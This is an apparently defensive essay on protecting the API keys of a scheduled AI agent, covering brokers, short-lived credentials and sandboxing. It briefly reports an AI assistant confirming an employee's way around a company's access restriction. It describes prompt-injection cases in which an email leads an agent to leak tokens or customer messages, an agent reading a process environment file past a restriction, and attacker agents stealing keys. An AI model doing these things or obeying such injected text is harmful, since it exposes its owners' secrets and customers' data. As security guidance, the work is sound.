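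Suppose our engineer chooses `unrestricted` and her network policy allows the whole internet. The agent follows instructions in an email and sends a request to an attacker's server, with the placeholder `$GITHUB_TOKEN` in the header. The broker replaces the placeholder on the way out, and the attacker receives the real token. This configuration would be little better than a plain environment variable against deliberate theft, though it would still help with accidents like the one NordLayer found, because the broker would keep the token out of the agent's transcripts.

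A list of hosts that may receive the key closes that route, though it takes some care. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` covers every subdomain, so if the company lets customers run their own sites on subdomains, one of those sites could receive the key. Anthropic's list also accepts only hostnames and numeric addresses, not paths within a site. The broker therefore can't use the list to distinguish the company's own repository from a stranger's, since requests for both go to `api.github.com`.

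Publishing sites pose a further problem if the broker replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers, which Anthropic offers as an option. An email could ask the agent to open a GitHub issue that includes the value of `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the agent complied, it would write the placeholder into the issue. Because GitHub is on the list of destinations, the broker would replace the placeholder with the real token, and GitHub would publish it. Our engineer's GitHub client sends its token in a header, so she can leave body substitution off. Docker avoids this problem by replacing custom secrets only in headers.

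A permitted service can also send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the headers it received. Docker's proxy searches responses for any custom secret it has inserted and masks what it finds, including copies in several common encodings. Docker warns that masking can fail, because a service might split the key across separate fields.

### Secrets managers that fill the environment

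A secrets manager, which people often confuse with a broker, stores keys in encrypted form and releases them to approved programs. If a start script fetches the keys and puts them in the environment, as Astrix's free tool does, the running agent still has the keys even though the `.env` file is gone.

A variable's name doesn't show whether it contains a real key or a placeholder. Docker's *Managing Secrets*, a guide to the company's tool for running agents, calls ordinary environment variables "the simplest approach", and each of those variables contains a real key. When the same tool runs an agent in a sandbox with Docker's AI gateway, the variable `DOCKER_TOKEN` contains a placeholder.

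Hiding a real key from the agent is difficult while the key is in the process. Microsoft (2026) examined Anthropic's GitHub Action, which removed sensitive variables from the environment before running shell commands. The agent's separate file-reading tool did not have the same restrictions, so the agent could open the process's environment file, `/proc/self/environ`, and read the key for Anthropic's models. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files, but as long as the process contains the key, any new tool could give the agent another way to read it.

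Malware running in the agent's process would also find the key. Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, studied Shai-Hulud, a family of attacks that spread through software packages, and found that the malware searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths. If our engineer's agent installed an infected package, a secrets manager would not protect keys it had already loaded into the environment. If the environment held only placeholders, the thief could not use them on any other machine.

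Some products keep only some of an agent's keys away from it. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox holds the key for AI models at a gateway, so an agent that followed an injected instruction to read its environment would find no usable model key. For other services, such as GitHub, NVIDIA describes injecting environment variables into the sandbox. Anyone relying on such a product should check each key separately, since the model key is often the one that does the least harm if stolen. In the 02:00 job, a spending cap already limits the damage from a stolen model key.

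A broker also works well with a secrets manager. Docker's proxy can fetch a key from 1Password or Amazon's secrets manager when it needs one, and the sandbox still gets only a placeholder. Without such a service, Docker keeps keys in the operating system's keychain. A Linux server with no desktop software, like our engineer's, usually has no keychain, so Docker falls back to a file on the host protected by file permissions. The agent could not read her keys, but someone who stole a copy of the disk could.

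| Arrangement | Are the real keys in a file on the server? | Are they in the agent's process? | Can the agent use them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `.env` file | Yes | Yes | Yes, anywhere |
| Secrets manager that fills the environment | No, though its own login token may be | Yes | Yes, anywhere |
| Docker's broker on a server without a keychain | Yes, outside the sandbox | No | Yes, at permitted hosts |
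| Broker that fetches keys from a secrets manager | No, though its own login token may be | No | Yes, at permitted hosts |

### Corvic's test of its own broker

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connector, a stored record of a service's address and key, instead of handling a placeholder. The vault then adds the key to requests for that address.

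Two experiments in Corvic's sandbox each used a single connector, one for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They included 16 probes in total, each with an expected result recorded in advance. Some probes looked for the key where an agent might find it, such as the environment, common credential files and the headers of its own requests. Others sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached the key to a request for the wrong destination.

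All 16 probes came out as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it held no key. The code could read `/proc/self/environ`, the file that had exposed the key in Microsoft's research, but the file contained no key. The echo services received no credentials either. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication while the GitHub connector was attached, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there.

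The FRED connector never authenticated because the vault was set to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they leaked, so this failure does not count against the 16. It does weaken the FRED experiment as a test for leaks, because the results don't confirm that the vault attached the key to any request, and a vault that never used the key would have passed the same probes. The GitHub experiment is stronger because a successful request showed that the vault was using the key.

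The study shows that the design can work, at least with one connector on one day, but it provides much less evidence about how well the vault would withstand an attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects (replies that send a request on to another address), a hostile service at a permitted address, or a model under prompt injection. They acknowledge these gaps and suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system with a vault as the most useful next step.

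### The agent can still use the key

A broker adds the key to both useful and harmful requests. If an email persuades our engineer's agent to overwrite a repository, the request goes to `api.github.com` like any other, and the broker attaches a token with write access to everything. The agent can also read private data through the broker and send it elsewhere without having the key.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after introducing a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15 because, as they concede, the vault does nothing to narrow what the service allows. These scores are judgements by people who work for the vault's maker, not measurements,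 so their admission about permissions is more credible than the large reductions they report for other threats.

One reply is that keeping the token secret is useful even if an attacker can still misuse the agent. An attacker who copies the GitHub token can use it from any machine until our engineer revokes it. If a broker holds the token instead, an attacker who takes control of the agent has to act through it while it runs, and the broker can record every request. When our engineer discovers the problem, she can stop the agent's access at once by disconnecting it from the broker.

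Kenney and colleagues recommend that a broker check the method and path of each request as well as its destination, so that it could permit new issues in one repository and refuse everything else. Other designs take the write permission away from the agent entirely. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by handing the agent's proposed changes to a separate job. But a broker that hides the key doesn't necessarily impose either of these limits on the agent's actions.

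People can also bypass the broker. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's official MCP connection kept an AI assistant out of pages in Confluence, the company's internal documentation system. An employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee may only have wanted to finish a task. People are likely to bypass a broker in the same way if it blocks something they need and they can easily create their own keys, so the company should provide an approved route for the work and restrict who can create keys.

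### Connections a web proxy cannot handle

The brokers described so far work on web requests that contain the key. The most dangerous credential in the 02:00 job is the database password, and PostgreSQL doesn't use web requests. In its usual login procedure, the client uses the password to calculate an answer to a challenge from the server, and never sends the password itself. If the client had a placeholder, it would calculate the wrong answer, and a proxy would find no placeholder to replace. Amazon's cloud services present a similar problem, because the client signs each request with its secret key instead of sending the key.

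This gap appears large in Apiiro's figures. Of the 1,379 secrets in the current settings files, 379 were database passwords and 43 were logins for SSH, the standard way to control a remote server. Together they make up about 31% of the total. An ordinary web proxy would not have handled database or SSH connections, so developers using one would probably still have given the agent those secrets.

Even some web traffic causes problems for a proxy. Docker's proxy doesn't add keys to unencrypted HTTP requests, and it can't mask a key that comes back over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. Some programs also check the format of their key at start-up and reject a placeholder that looks wrong, which is one reason Docker lets users choose the placeholder for a custom secret. A program that accepts only certificates it already knows will reject the proxy's certificate.

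Each kind of connection needs its own arrangement. Docker handles SSH by having the sandbox get signatures from a program on the host, so the private key never enters the sandbox. For the database, our engineer could write a small web service that holds the password and whose only function is to return the previous day's emails. The agent would call that service and have no database login. This takes more work than setting a variable, but it also prevents the agent from running other queries.

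### Many keys in one place

A broker can hold the keys for many agents, which makes it attractive to attackers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies use to reach several AI providers. These versions collected credentials from the machines where people installed them. A gateway like this often holds a key for every provider behind it, so one bad update could expose them all. Attackers also look for AI gateways left open to the internet.

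Hosted secret stores have the same weakness. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets customers had stored for their applications. It advised affected customers to replace their secrets. Kenney and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

Whether a broker makes things worse depends on what it replaces. Our engineer's four keys are already together in one process that reads email from strangers and runs commands a model has written. A broker does neither, so an outsider has fewer ways to influence it. The LiteLLM attack did not need a gateway either, because the malicious package would have read the keys from the environment of any agent that installed it.

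If ten agents share a broker, whoever breaks into it gets the keys for all ten. Our engineer can avoid this by giving each job its own broker, or at least by limiting which agents can use which keys. Docker makes a stored service key available to every sandbox unless the user assigns it to a particular one. The engineer should also check broker updates before installing them, since a malicious update would have access to the real keys.

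With a hosted broker, she can't control how many other customers' keys the system holds. If someone broke into it, she would have to replace every key, as Vercel's customers had to.

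## The case for narrow, short-lived credentials

A broker would hide the GitHub token from our engineer's agent, but the token could still write to every repository and would work next year. People who favour narrow, short-lived credentials would limit the token itself. They expect someone to steal or misuse a key eventually, wherever the owner keeps it, and the damage depends on what the key permits and how long it stays valid.

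Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that NIST, the US government's standards agency, also recommends that services issue an agent's credentials on demand, restrict them to the intended recipient, and make them valid only for as long as the agent needs them.

### Narrowing a key

An owner can limit the operations a key permits, the data it reaches, the network addresses it works from and the money it can spend. The database password needs this most. In PostgreSQL, two commands create a safer login:

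```
CREATE ROLE triage_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...' VALID UNTIL '2027-03-01';
GRANT SELECT ON support_emails TO triage_reader;
```

The login can read one table, and its password expires in March 2027. PostgreSQL gives the login no access to other tables unless someone has opened them to every user.

The agent can still read every support email, including the private things customers write. Our engineer could narrow the login's access further with a view, which is a stored query that the agent can read like a table. If the view covered only the previous day's messages, a thief would get one day of mail instead of several years. She couldn't restrict access much further, because the agent needs to read new emails to do its job.

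GitHub lets her restrict a token to issues in one repository. This is still slightly more access than the job needs, because the permission to open issues also covers editing and closing them. An injected instruction could make the agent close every open issue, which would be annoying but easy to reverse. For Slack, she could replace the token with a webhook, a secret web address that posts to one channel.

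An address limit makes a service reject a key sent from the wrong machine or network. PostgreSQL can apply one to each login. The limit works well against a thief who copies the key to another computer, but it doesn't restrict the agent, whose requests come from the right address. It also requires a fixed address. Our engineer's server has one, but GitHub's standard hosted machines use changing addresses shared with other customers.

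A spending cap matters most for model API keys, which thieves can use heavily without accessing any of the owner's data. An attacker who stole one from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used about $600,000 worth of credits. Services that don't charge by use can limit requests per minute instead.

### One key for each job

Suppose our engineer builds a second agent that updates the company's documentation, and gives it the same GitHub token. The token now needs access to issues for one job and to files for the other, so both agents get both permissions. Each job she adds makes the shared token broader. GitHub's log would also show the same token for both agents, so if a file changed unexpectedly, she couldn't tell which agent had changed it.

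Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* recommends giving each agent its own identity, permissions and owner, and testing in advance that someone can revoke its access. The drawback is the number of keys, since ten jobs with four keys each would need forty. If the keys expired, a job could fail at 02:00 because nobody had renewed one. People probably share keys partly to avoid this work.

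### Workload identity, step by step

With workload identity, nobody has to create or renew a key for the job. The platform that runs the job signs a statement identifying it, and another service exchanges that statement for a short-lived token.

Suppose our engineer moves her agent from cron to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, which can also start them on a timer. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* explains how such a job can use the company's models without a stored key. (WIF stands for workload identity federation.) She first registers GitHub with Anthropic as a trusted signer and creates a service account for the job. She then writes a rule for which statements Anthropic should accept. In simplified form, it might look like this:

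```
issuer:      https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
subject:     repo:acme/triage:ref:refs/heads/main
audience:    https://api.anthropic.com
event_name:  schedule
lifetime:    600 seconds
```

The subject is the main branch of one repository, and the audience is the service that the statement is for. The event name restricts the rule to runs that a timer started. At 02:00 the exchange goes as follows:

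1. GitHub starts the job and gives it a web address and a temporary request token, both in environment variables. The job uses them to ask for a statement addressed to Anthropic. GitHub allows this only if the job's configuration includes the permission `id-token: write`.
2. GitHub returns the statement, signed with its private key. The statement names the repository, the branch, the workflow (the file of instructions that GitHub is running) and the event that started it. It expires after about five minutes.
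3. The job sends the statement to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, then checks each of these details, known as claims, against the rule. If the statement came from another repository, Anthropic would refuse it.
4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. The job attaches it to its requests to the model, as it would an API key.

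According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a rule can set a token's lifetime to between one minute and 24 hours, and the default is one hour. But a token can't last more than twice the statement's remaining lifetime. GitHub's statements last about five minutes, so our engineer's tokens would last about ten minutes at most, even if she left the rule at one hour. Anthropic's software library requests a new token shortly before the old one expires, so a longer job can continue as long as it has a fresh statement.

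The move would also replace her stored GitHub token with a temporary one that GitHub gives each job for its own repository. The engineer can use the job's configuration to limit that token to issues. The Slack credential and the database password would probably remain stored secrets, because the exchange works only if the receiving service accepts it. Her database also refuses connections from outside the company's network, so she would have to run GitHub's job software on her own server or give GitHub's machines a way in, which could create a worse problem than the original one.

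### Which model providers accept it

Anthropic accepts signed statements from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, GitHub Actions, and other systems that follow the OpenID Connect standard, including Kubernetes and Okta. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can log in to those clouds in a similar way when they run Anthropic's GitHub Action.

OpenAI also accepts the exchange. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* covers its API, and a separate procedure covers Codex, its coding agent. An administrator can restrict the resulting token to particular operations, such as requesting output from a model. If the administrator sets no restriction, the token can do whatever its service account can do.

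A short-lived token can therefore still be broad. By default, Anthropic's token gives the same access as an ordinary API key for the same workspace (a division of a customer's account with its own usage limits). Our engineer would need to give the nightly job a separate workspace to prevent its token from being used to access the company's other work with Claude.

### Mistakes in the rule

The rule can also be too broad. If our engineer trusted every repository whose name begins with `acme/`, any job in the company's GitHub account could request a token. Anthropic warns that such a rule could also match jobs started by a pull request (a proposed code change), which outsiders can often open. OpenAI advises customers to name the exact workflow file, since several workflows can share a display name.

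Even a precise rule depends on who can change the trusted code. Anyone who can edit the program that the workflow runs can make it request a token and use that token for something else. Our engineer's agent could do this with its current GitHub token, so she would have to narrow the GitHub token before workload identity gave her much protection.

If `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is still in the environment, Anthropic's library uses that permanent key without warning instead of getting a short-lived credential through the new exchange. The job still works, so an engineer might think the switch is complete. Anthropic recommends running a command that shows which credential is active, removing the old key everywhere, and then revoking it.

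### How much time expiry removes

Suppose the nightly job gets a token that lasts 15 minutes. Over a year, its tokens are valid for 365 × 15 = 5,475 minutes, or about 91 hours. A permanent key is valid for all 8,760 hours, which is 96 times as long.

The difference is much larger for someone who copies a single token, because the 91 hours are spread over 365 tokens that each work for only 15 minutes.

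Expiry protects much less against an attacker who controls the job, because the attacker gets a new token every night when the job does. On GitHub Actions, the job can request a fresh statement at any time while it runs, and the agent's shell inherits the variables needed to make the request. Someone who controlled the job for a month would have 7.5 hours of access in total, which is plenty of time to do harm.

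Expiry also fails if the token can create other credentials. An attacker with 15 minutes of access could create a key that never expires. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, written by a GitGuardian employee, lists new keys, accounts and permissions among the usual ways attackers keep access after the owner replaces a stolen credential. An agent's token should almost never be able to add any of these, and our engineer's job doesn't need to.

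### Leaked keys that still work

The best-known figures on long-lived keys come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets and managing the credentials that software uses. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

Many of those secrets may not have worked. GitGuardian found about 45% of them with generic detectors, which flag strings that look like secrets based on their randomness and context. A smaller group of 24,008 distinct secrets came from configuration files for MCP servers, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. The true share could be higher, because GitGuardian can't test every type of key.

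Leaked credentials can remain valid for years. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

GitGuardian's headline goes too far in applying the 64% to all secrets leaked in 2022. The retest left out keys that owners had revoked before GitGuardian first checked them, so it over-represents careless owners, whom expiry helps most. If those keys had lasted at most one year, all of them would have stopped working by the end of 2023, whether or not anyone noticed the leak. GitGuardian gains from making the problem look serious, and there seems to be no independent retest, but expiry would still look useful unless the survival rate were wrong by a very large margin.

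### Why people don't replace keys

To rotate, or replace, a key that can't expire, the owner creates a second key, switches the job to it, checks that the next run works, and revokes the first. GitGuardian thinks many teams never do this because they have copied the key into build systems, software images and suppliers' settings, and something will break if they miss a copy.

GitGuardian analysed what the malware in one of the Shai-Hulud attacks had taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of the infected machines, 59% were build servers rather than personal computers.

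Large companies can also fail to replace stolen keys. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that someone used Microsoft's stolen GitHub Actions secrets to publish malicious software packages in May 2026. Outside researchers believe that Microsoft never rotated those secrets and that the same attacker later used them to compromise 73 repositories. If the researchers are right, credentials that lasted a day would have prevented the second attack but not the first.

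Rotating keys on a fixed schedule gives much weaker protection than issuing a token for each run. If our engineer replaced a key every 30 days, a thief who copied it at a random moment could use it for 15 days on average. Help Net Security suggests rotating when something changes, such as the job's code or permissions, or when the job behaves suspiciously. That would end some thieves' access sooner, but it still depends on someone noticing the change or software replacing the key automatically.

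### Attacks that take minutes

The main objection to narrow, short-lived credentials is that attackers now work too fast for expiry to matter. Much of the evidence involves ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program published in July 2026. An operator gives ARTEX a goal, and its AI agents plan and carry out the steps. It was meant for testing a company's own defences, but attackers soon adopted it.

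Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in, then used those secrets inside the affected organizations. In one case, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets, five minutes after it started searching. Help Net Security reports that when some requests failed, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

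The five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which is still faster than most companies replace keys.

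GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository to test how well an agent running on ARTEX could find secrets. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, and it started looking within 13 seconds even when its instructions never mentioned credentials. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only its ability to find them.

Amazon found a larger operation when its network of decoy servers received requests from ARTEX agents in October and early November 2026. The requests contained the agents' records of their work. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents took keys from AI gateways and other AI applications that were exposed to the internet. They checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the model calls they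 needed to find more keys. In one campaign, the operators told the agents to grade each stolen credential by what it could reach. Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into every target in their records.

Google's threat researchers reported a similarly fast attack. In less than six hours, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials. The researchers separately found a server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets and a dashboard for sorting and checking them.

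Cloudflare, which provides network and hosting services, investigated the theft of a token that gave access to an entire customer account. The token came from a compromised software build and release system, and it had no address restriction or rate limit. The Columbus Post reports that the attackers made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm whether any of the requests succeeded.

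### What limits would have changed

The five minutes in Microsoft's case began when the agent started searching. The secret had already been on GitHub for some time, perhaps years, so the five minutes were not the time between the leak and the theft, as the objection implies. Expiry helps mainly by disabling a leaked credential before an attacker finds it. If the application had used 15-minute tokens, the agent would have found an expired one, unless someone had published it in the previous 15 minutes.

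The objection is much stronger when an attacker steals a token from a running job. A fifteen-minute token lasts three times as long as Microsoft's agent needed. Expiry would not have protected the data in that case, so the owner would have had to rely on the token's scope or an address limit.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each limit would have done. The public accounts leave out details that could change some entries, such as what the stolen credentials were meant for.

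| Case | Token that expires after 15 minutes | Only the permissions the job needs | Address limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: secret found on GitHub | Very probably prevents the login | Prevents the theft if the application had no need for the vault | Prevents the login if the application has a fixed address |
| Amazon: keys taken from AI gateways | Makes the pooled keys useless, but not while the attacker controls the gateway | A spending cap limits the loss on each key | Prevents use elsewhere, but not through the gateway |
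| Cloudflare: account-level token | Leaves time for about 100 of the 400 requests | Probably blocks the database requests | Prevents use from outside the build system |

In Cloudflare's case, even 100 requests could have been enough to copy everything of value, so expiry would have been the weakest of the three limits. Narrower scope would probably have helped most, because a system that releases software rarely needs to copy whole databases. A rate limit would also have slowed the attackers and perhaps drawn attention to them.

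Address limits can fail when an attacker works from inside an organization's own systems. In the six-hour campaign that Google investigated, the attacker had already broken into an organization's cloud systems and sent requests from there, so the requests came from legitimate addresses.

Another ARTEX case shows how much access a supplier's credentials can give. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* describes a group that made more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organizations. Microsoft saw no successful logins. The group also obtained application credentials for ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service that many companies had already given access to their Microsoft 365 systems, and used them to try to enter those systems. Microsoft judged that the wider campaign gained privileged access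 at several organizations, although most attempts failed. A separate credential for each customer would have limited what any one theft exposed, but a thief who reached the supplier's credential store might have taken them all.

Expiry is most useful for keys that nobody uses any more. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at Barracuda, a security company, that began with an unused cloud key and led to about ten compromised cloud accounts in 44 hours. If the key had expired when its job ended, the attacker could not have used it to begin the attack.

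### The missing measurements

The attackers' pool of keys and their dashboard of 23,800 secrets suggest that many stolen keys remain useful for some time after the theft. Attackers would have less reason to store and sort keys that expired within minutes. But they built those collections when long-lived keys were common, and if most tokens lasted 15 minutes, they would try to use each one immediately.

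How much expiry would help depends on how old credentials are when attackers first misuse them. Service providers have much of this information in their logs. For each stolen credential, they could publish when it was issued, leaked (if known), first misused, and revoked by its owner. They could also record whether the misuse came from the original job or another machine, and whether the credential had permissions the job never used.

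Researchers could measure how soon attackers try leaked keys by leaving harmless decoys in public repositories and exposed logs. If most attempts came days later, 15-minute tokens would expire before most attackers tried them, but if attempts came within a minute or two, owners would gain more from narrowing permissions. The decoys would not show how often attackers take keys from an agent during a run, which an engineer would also need to know before deciding how much a short lifetime would help.

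## The case for limiting what the agent can do

Suppose our engineer has followed all the advice so far. A broker holds her GitHub token, which only permits work on issues in one repository and expires after ten minutes. One night, a stranger sends an email asking the agent to file a bug report and include the last twenty support messages "for context". If the agent complies and the repository is public, anyone can read those customers' private messages. The attacker never had the token, and the agent used it only to open an issue, as it was meant to.

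People who favour limiting the agent's actions worry about scheduled agents with broad API keys because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) puts it, a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized". They assume that an attacker will sometimes control the agent, so they propose containment.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because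 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for each file. Refusing to write to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Refusing to write anywhere in the directory might have blocked customers who had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

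Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't supply one, and typing the file's name wouldn't grant access to it.

Our engineer's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. A stranger who emails the support address has no permission to open issues or read other customers' messages. The agent has both permissions, and the stranger's email influences how it uses them. Kenneth Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, points out that an agent also combines credentials. Each may be suitably narrow, but together they give the agent more access than anyone would have given a single account. For example, an agent with a login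 that can only read emails and a token that can only open issues can publish the emails in an issue.

Capabilities would solve part of this problem. The engineer could replace the shell and the token with a single tool that opens issues in one repository, so an email that named another repository would have no effect. But while Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote the customer's output, a model receives the engineer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell them apart. It could use the tool for either person's purposes, so the engineer also has to limit what the tool accepts.

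### How GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a job

GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, applies such limits to agents that run on a schedule or in response to events. The owner describes the task in a text file, with settings at the top, and chooses an agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot. GitHub's software then converts the file into a GitHub Actions job. In simplified form, the settings for a nightly job might look like this:

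```
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 2 * * *"
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    max: 3
```

The agent starts at 02:00. It can read the repository's code and issues, contact basic infrastructure and Python's package sites, and propose up to three new issues. In the default strict mode, the software rejects a file that gives the agent write permission or allows a wildcard domain.

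GitHub's *Under the hood* bases the design on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and misuse the channels it is supposed to use. An ordinary GitHub Actions job would give such an agent many opportunities, because every program in the job can see the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Security Architecture* leaves some attacks out of scope, including covert channels, which carry information by indirect means such as the timing of permitted requests.

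### The sandbox and its network

GitHub runs the agent in a container, a sandbox in which the operating system's kernel gives programs their own restricted view of files, other processes and the network. Any malicious package the agent installs gets the same restricted view. The container still shares a kernel with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker escape the container. GitHub offers an optional small virtual machine for stronger isolation.

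A sandbox can easily make an agent less useful, and GitHub acknowledges "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools, and many fail in a bare container. Reinstalling these tools inside the container would have meant allowing more network destinations. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can use the tools already on the machine, but it could also read any sensitive folder GitHub forgot to cover.

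Egress control limits which network destinations the agent can reach, and it is enforced outside the agent. The agent's container has no direct connection to the internet. A firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy, which checks each destination against a list of allowed destinations in the settings. The set-up program drops its permission to change the firewall's rules before it starts the agent, so the agent can't use its shell to remove them. If an injected instruction tells the agent to send a file to an attacker's server that isn't on the list, the request fails even if the agent follows the instruction.

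A separate proxy holds the model key and acts as a credential broker for model calls. Another container, the MCP gateway, starts the agent's MCP servers and holds their credentials. GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't distinguish between the agent and other code in the agent's container, so a malicious package could still make model calls at the owner's expense. GitHub limits this loss with spending caps, which by default stop a run at 1,000 credits ($10) and a workflow at $50 a day.

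GitHub also filters what the agent reads. On a public repository, the gateway by default removes content written by anyone other than the owners, members and collaborators. This is a strong protection against strangers' instructions, but it would also keep a job that sorts strangers' bug reports from seeing them. The job's owner would have to relax the filter or ask a trusted colleague to approve each report first.

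A weaker filter cleans up the text itself. Microsoft found attackers hiding instructions in HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display but a model can read. GitHub replaces the comment's angle brackets with parentheses so that a person can see the hidden text, but the model can still read it.

### Staged writes

The agent can't change anything on GitHub directly. When it calls the tool for creating an issue, the tool records a proposal in a file and the repository stays as it was. This is a staged write, a change that the agent proposes and a separate step checks before it takes effect. After the agent finishes, the job continues as follows:

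1. Software searches the job's output files for the exact values of its secrets and masks them.
2. A separate job gives the proposals to an AI model, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. This job has no write permission. If it finds a threat, the workflow normally stops.
3. Ordinary code checks that the owner allowed this kind of change, enforces the limit on the number, and removes unwanted content such as links to unapproved sites.
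4. A final job makes the changes that remain. It has only the permissions those changes need, so a job that creates issues can't edit code.

The first check can miss a secret in altered form, as Docker's masking can, but GitHub keeps the credentials away from the agent anyway.

Running the checks after the agent exits prevents it from learning why a check rejected its proposal and rewording the proposal until it passes, at least during the same run.

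The limit on the number of changes works best against spam. With the settings above, an attacker who controlled the agent every night for a month could create at most 90 issues, but with our engineer's current agent, the attacker could create thousands in one night. The limit does much less to prevent leaks, because a single issue can hold a lot of private text. An owner who doesn't yet trust the settings can switch on a preview mode, which shows each proposed change without making it.

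GitHub also keeps logs at each boundary. The firewall records the destinations the agent contacted, the model proxy records its calls to the model, and the gateway records which tools it used. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the container, such as reading environment variables. These logs would help our engineer work out in the morning what the agent had read and where it had sent it, but they don't stop an attack that gets past the other limits.

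GitHub wrote all of these descriptions of its own product. There seems to be no independent measurement of how many attacks the combination stops.

### The rule against combining three abilities

GitHub explains its design with a rule that the software developer Simon Willison popularized. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he warned against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that tells it to find the data and send it to them. Willison thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three.

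He is sceptical of products that try to detect malicious instructions, and considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade. For example, if each malicious email to a support inbox has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can learn from the failures, which would probably make the odds worse for the defender.

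Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the rule to harmful changes as well as theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, which is hard to provide at 02:00.

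Meta's original diagram marked any combination of two of the properties as "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected, in his *Prompt injection* series (2025), that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it sees no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B could only change things that don't matter much, such as files in a test environment. Meta soon changed the label to "lower risk".

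The 02:00 job has all three properties, but only its ability to communicate and change things is easy to remove. If the agent read emails only from trusted senders, it would ignore most customers, and it can't avoid private data because the customers' emails are private. If the agent can only propose issues in a private repository and has no other network access, a stranger can still mislead it but will find it much harder to get any information back.

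### Whether models still need the rule

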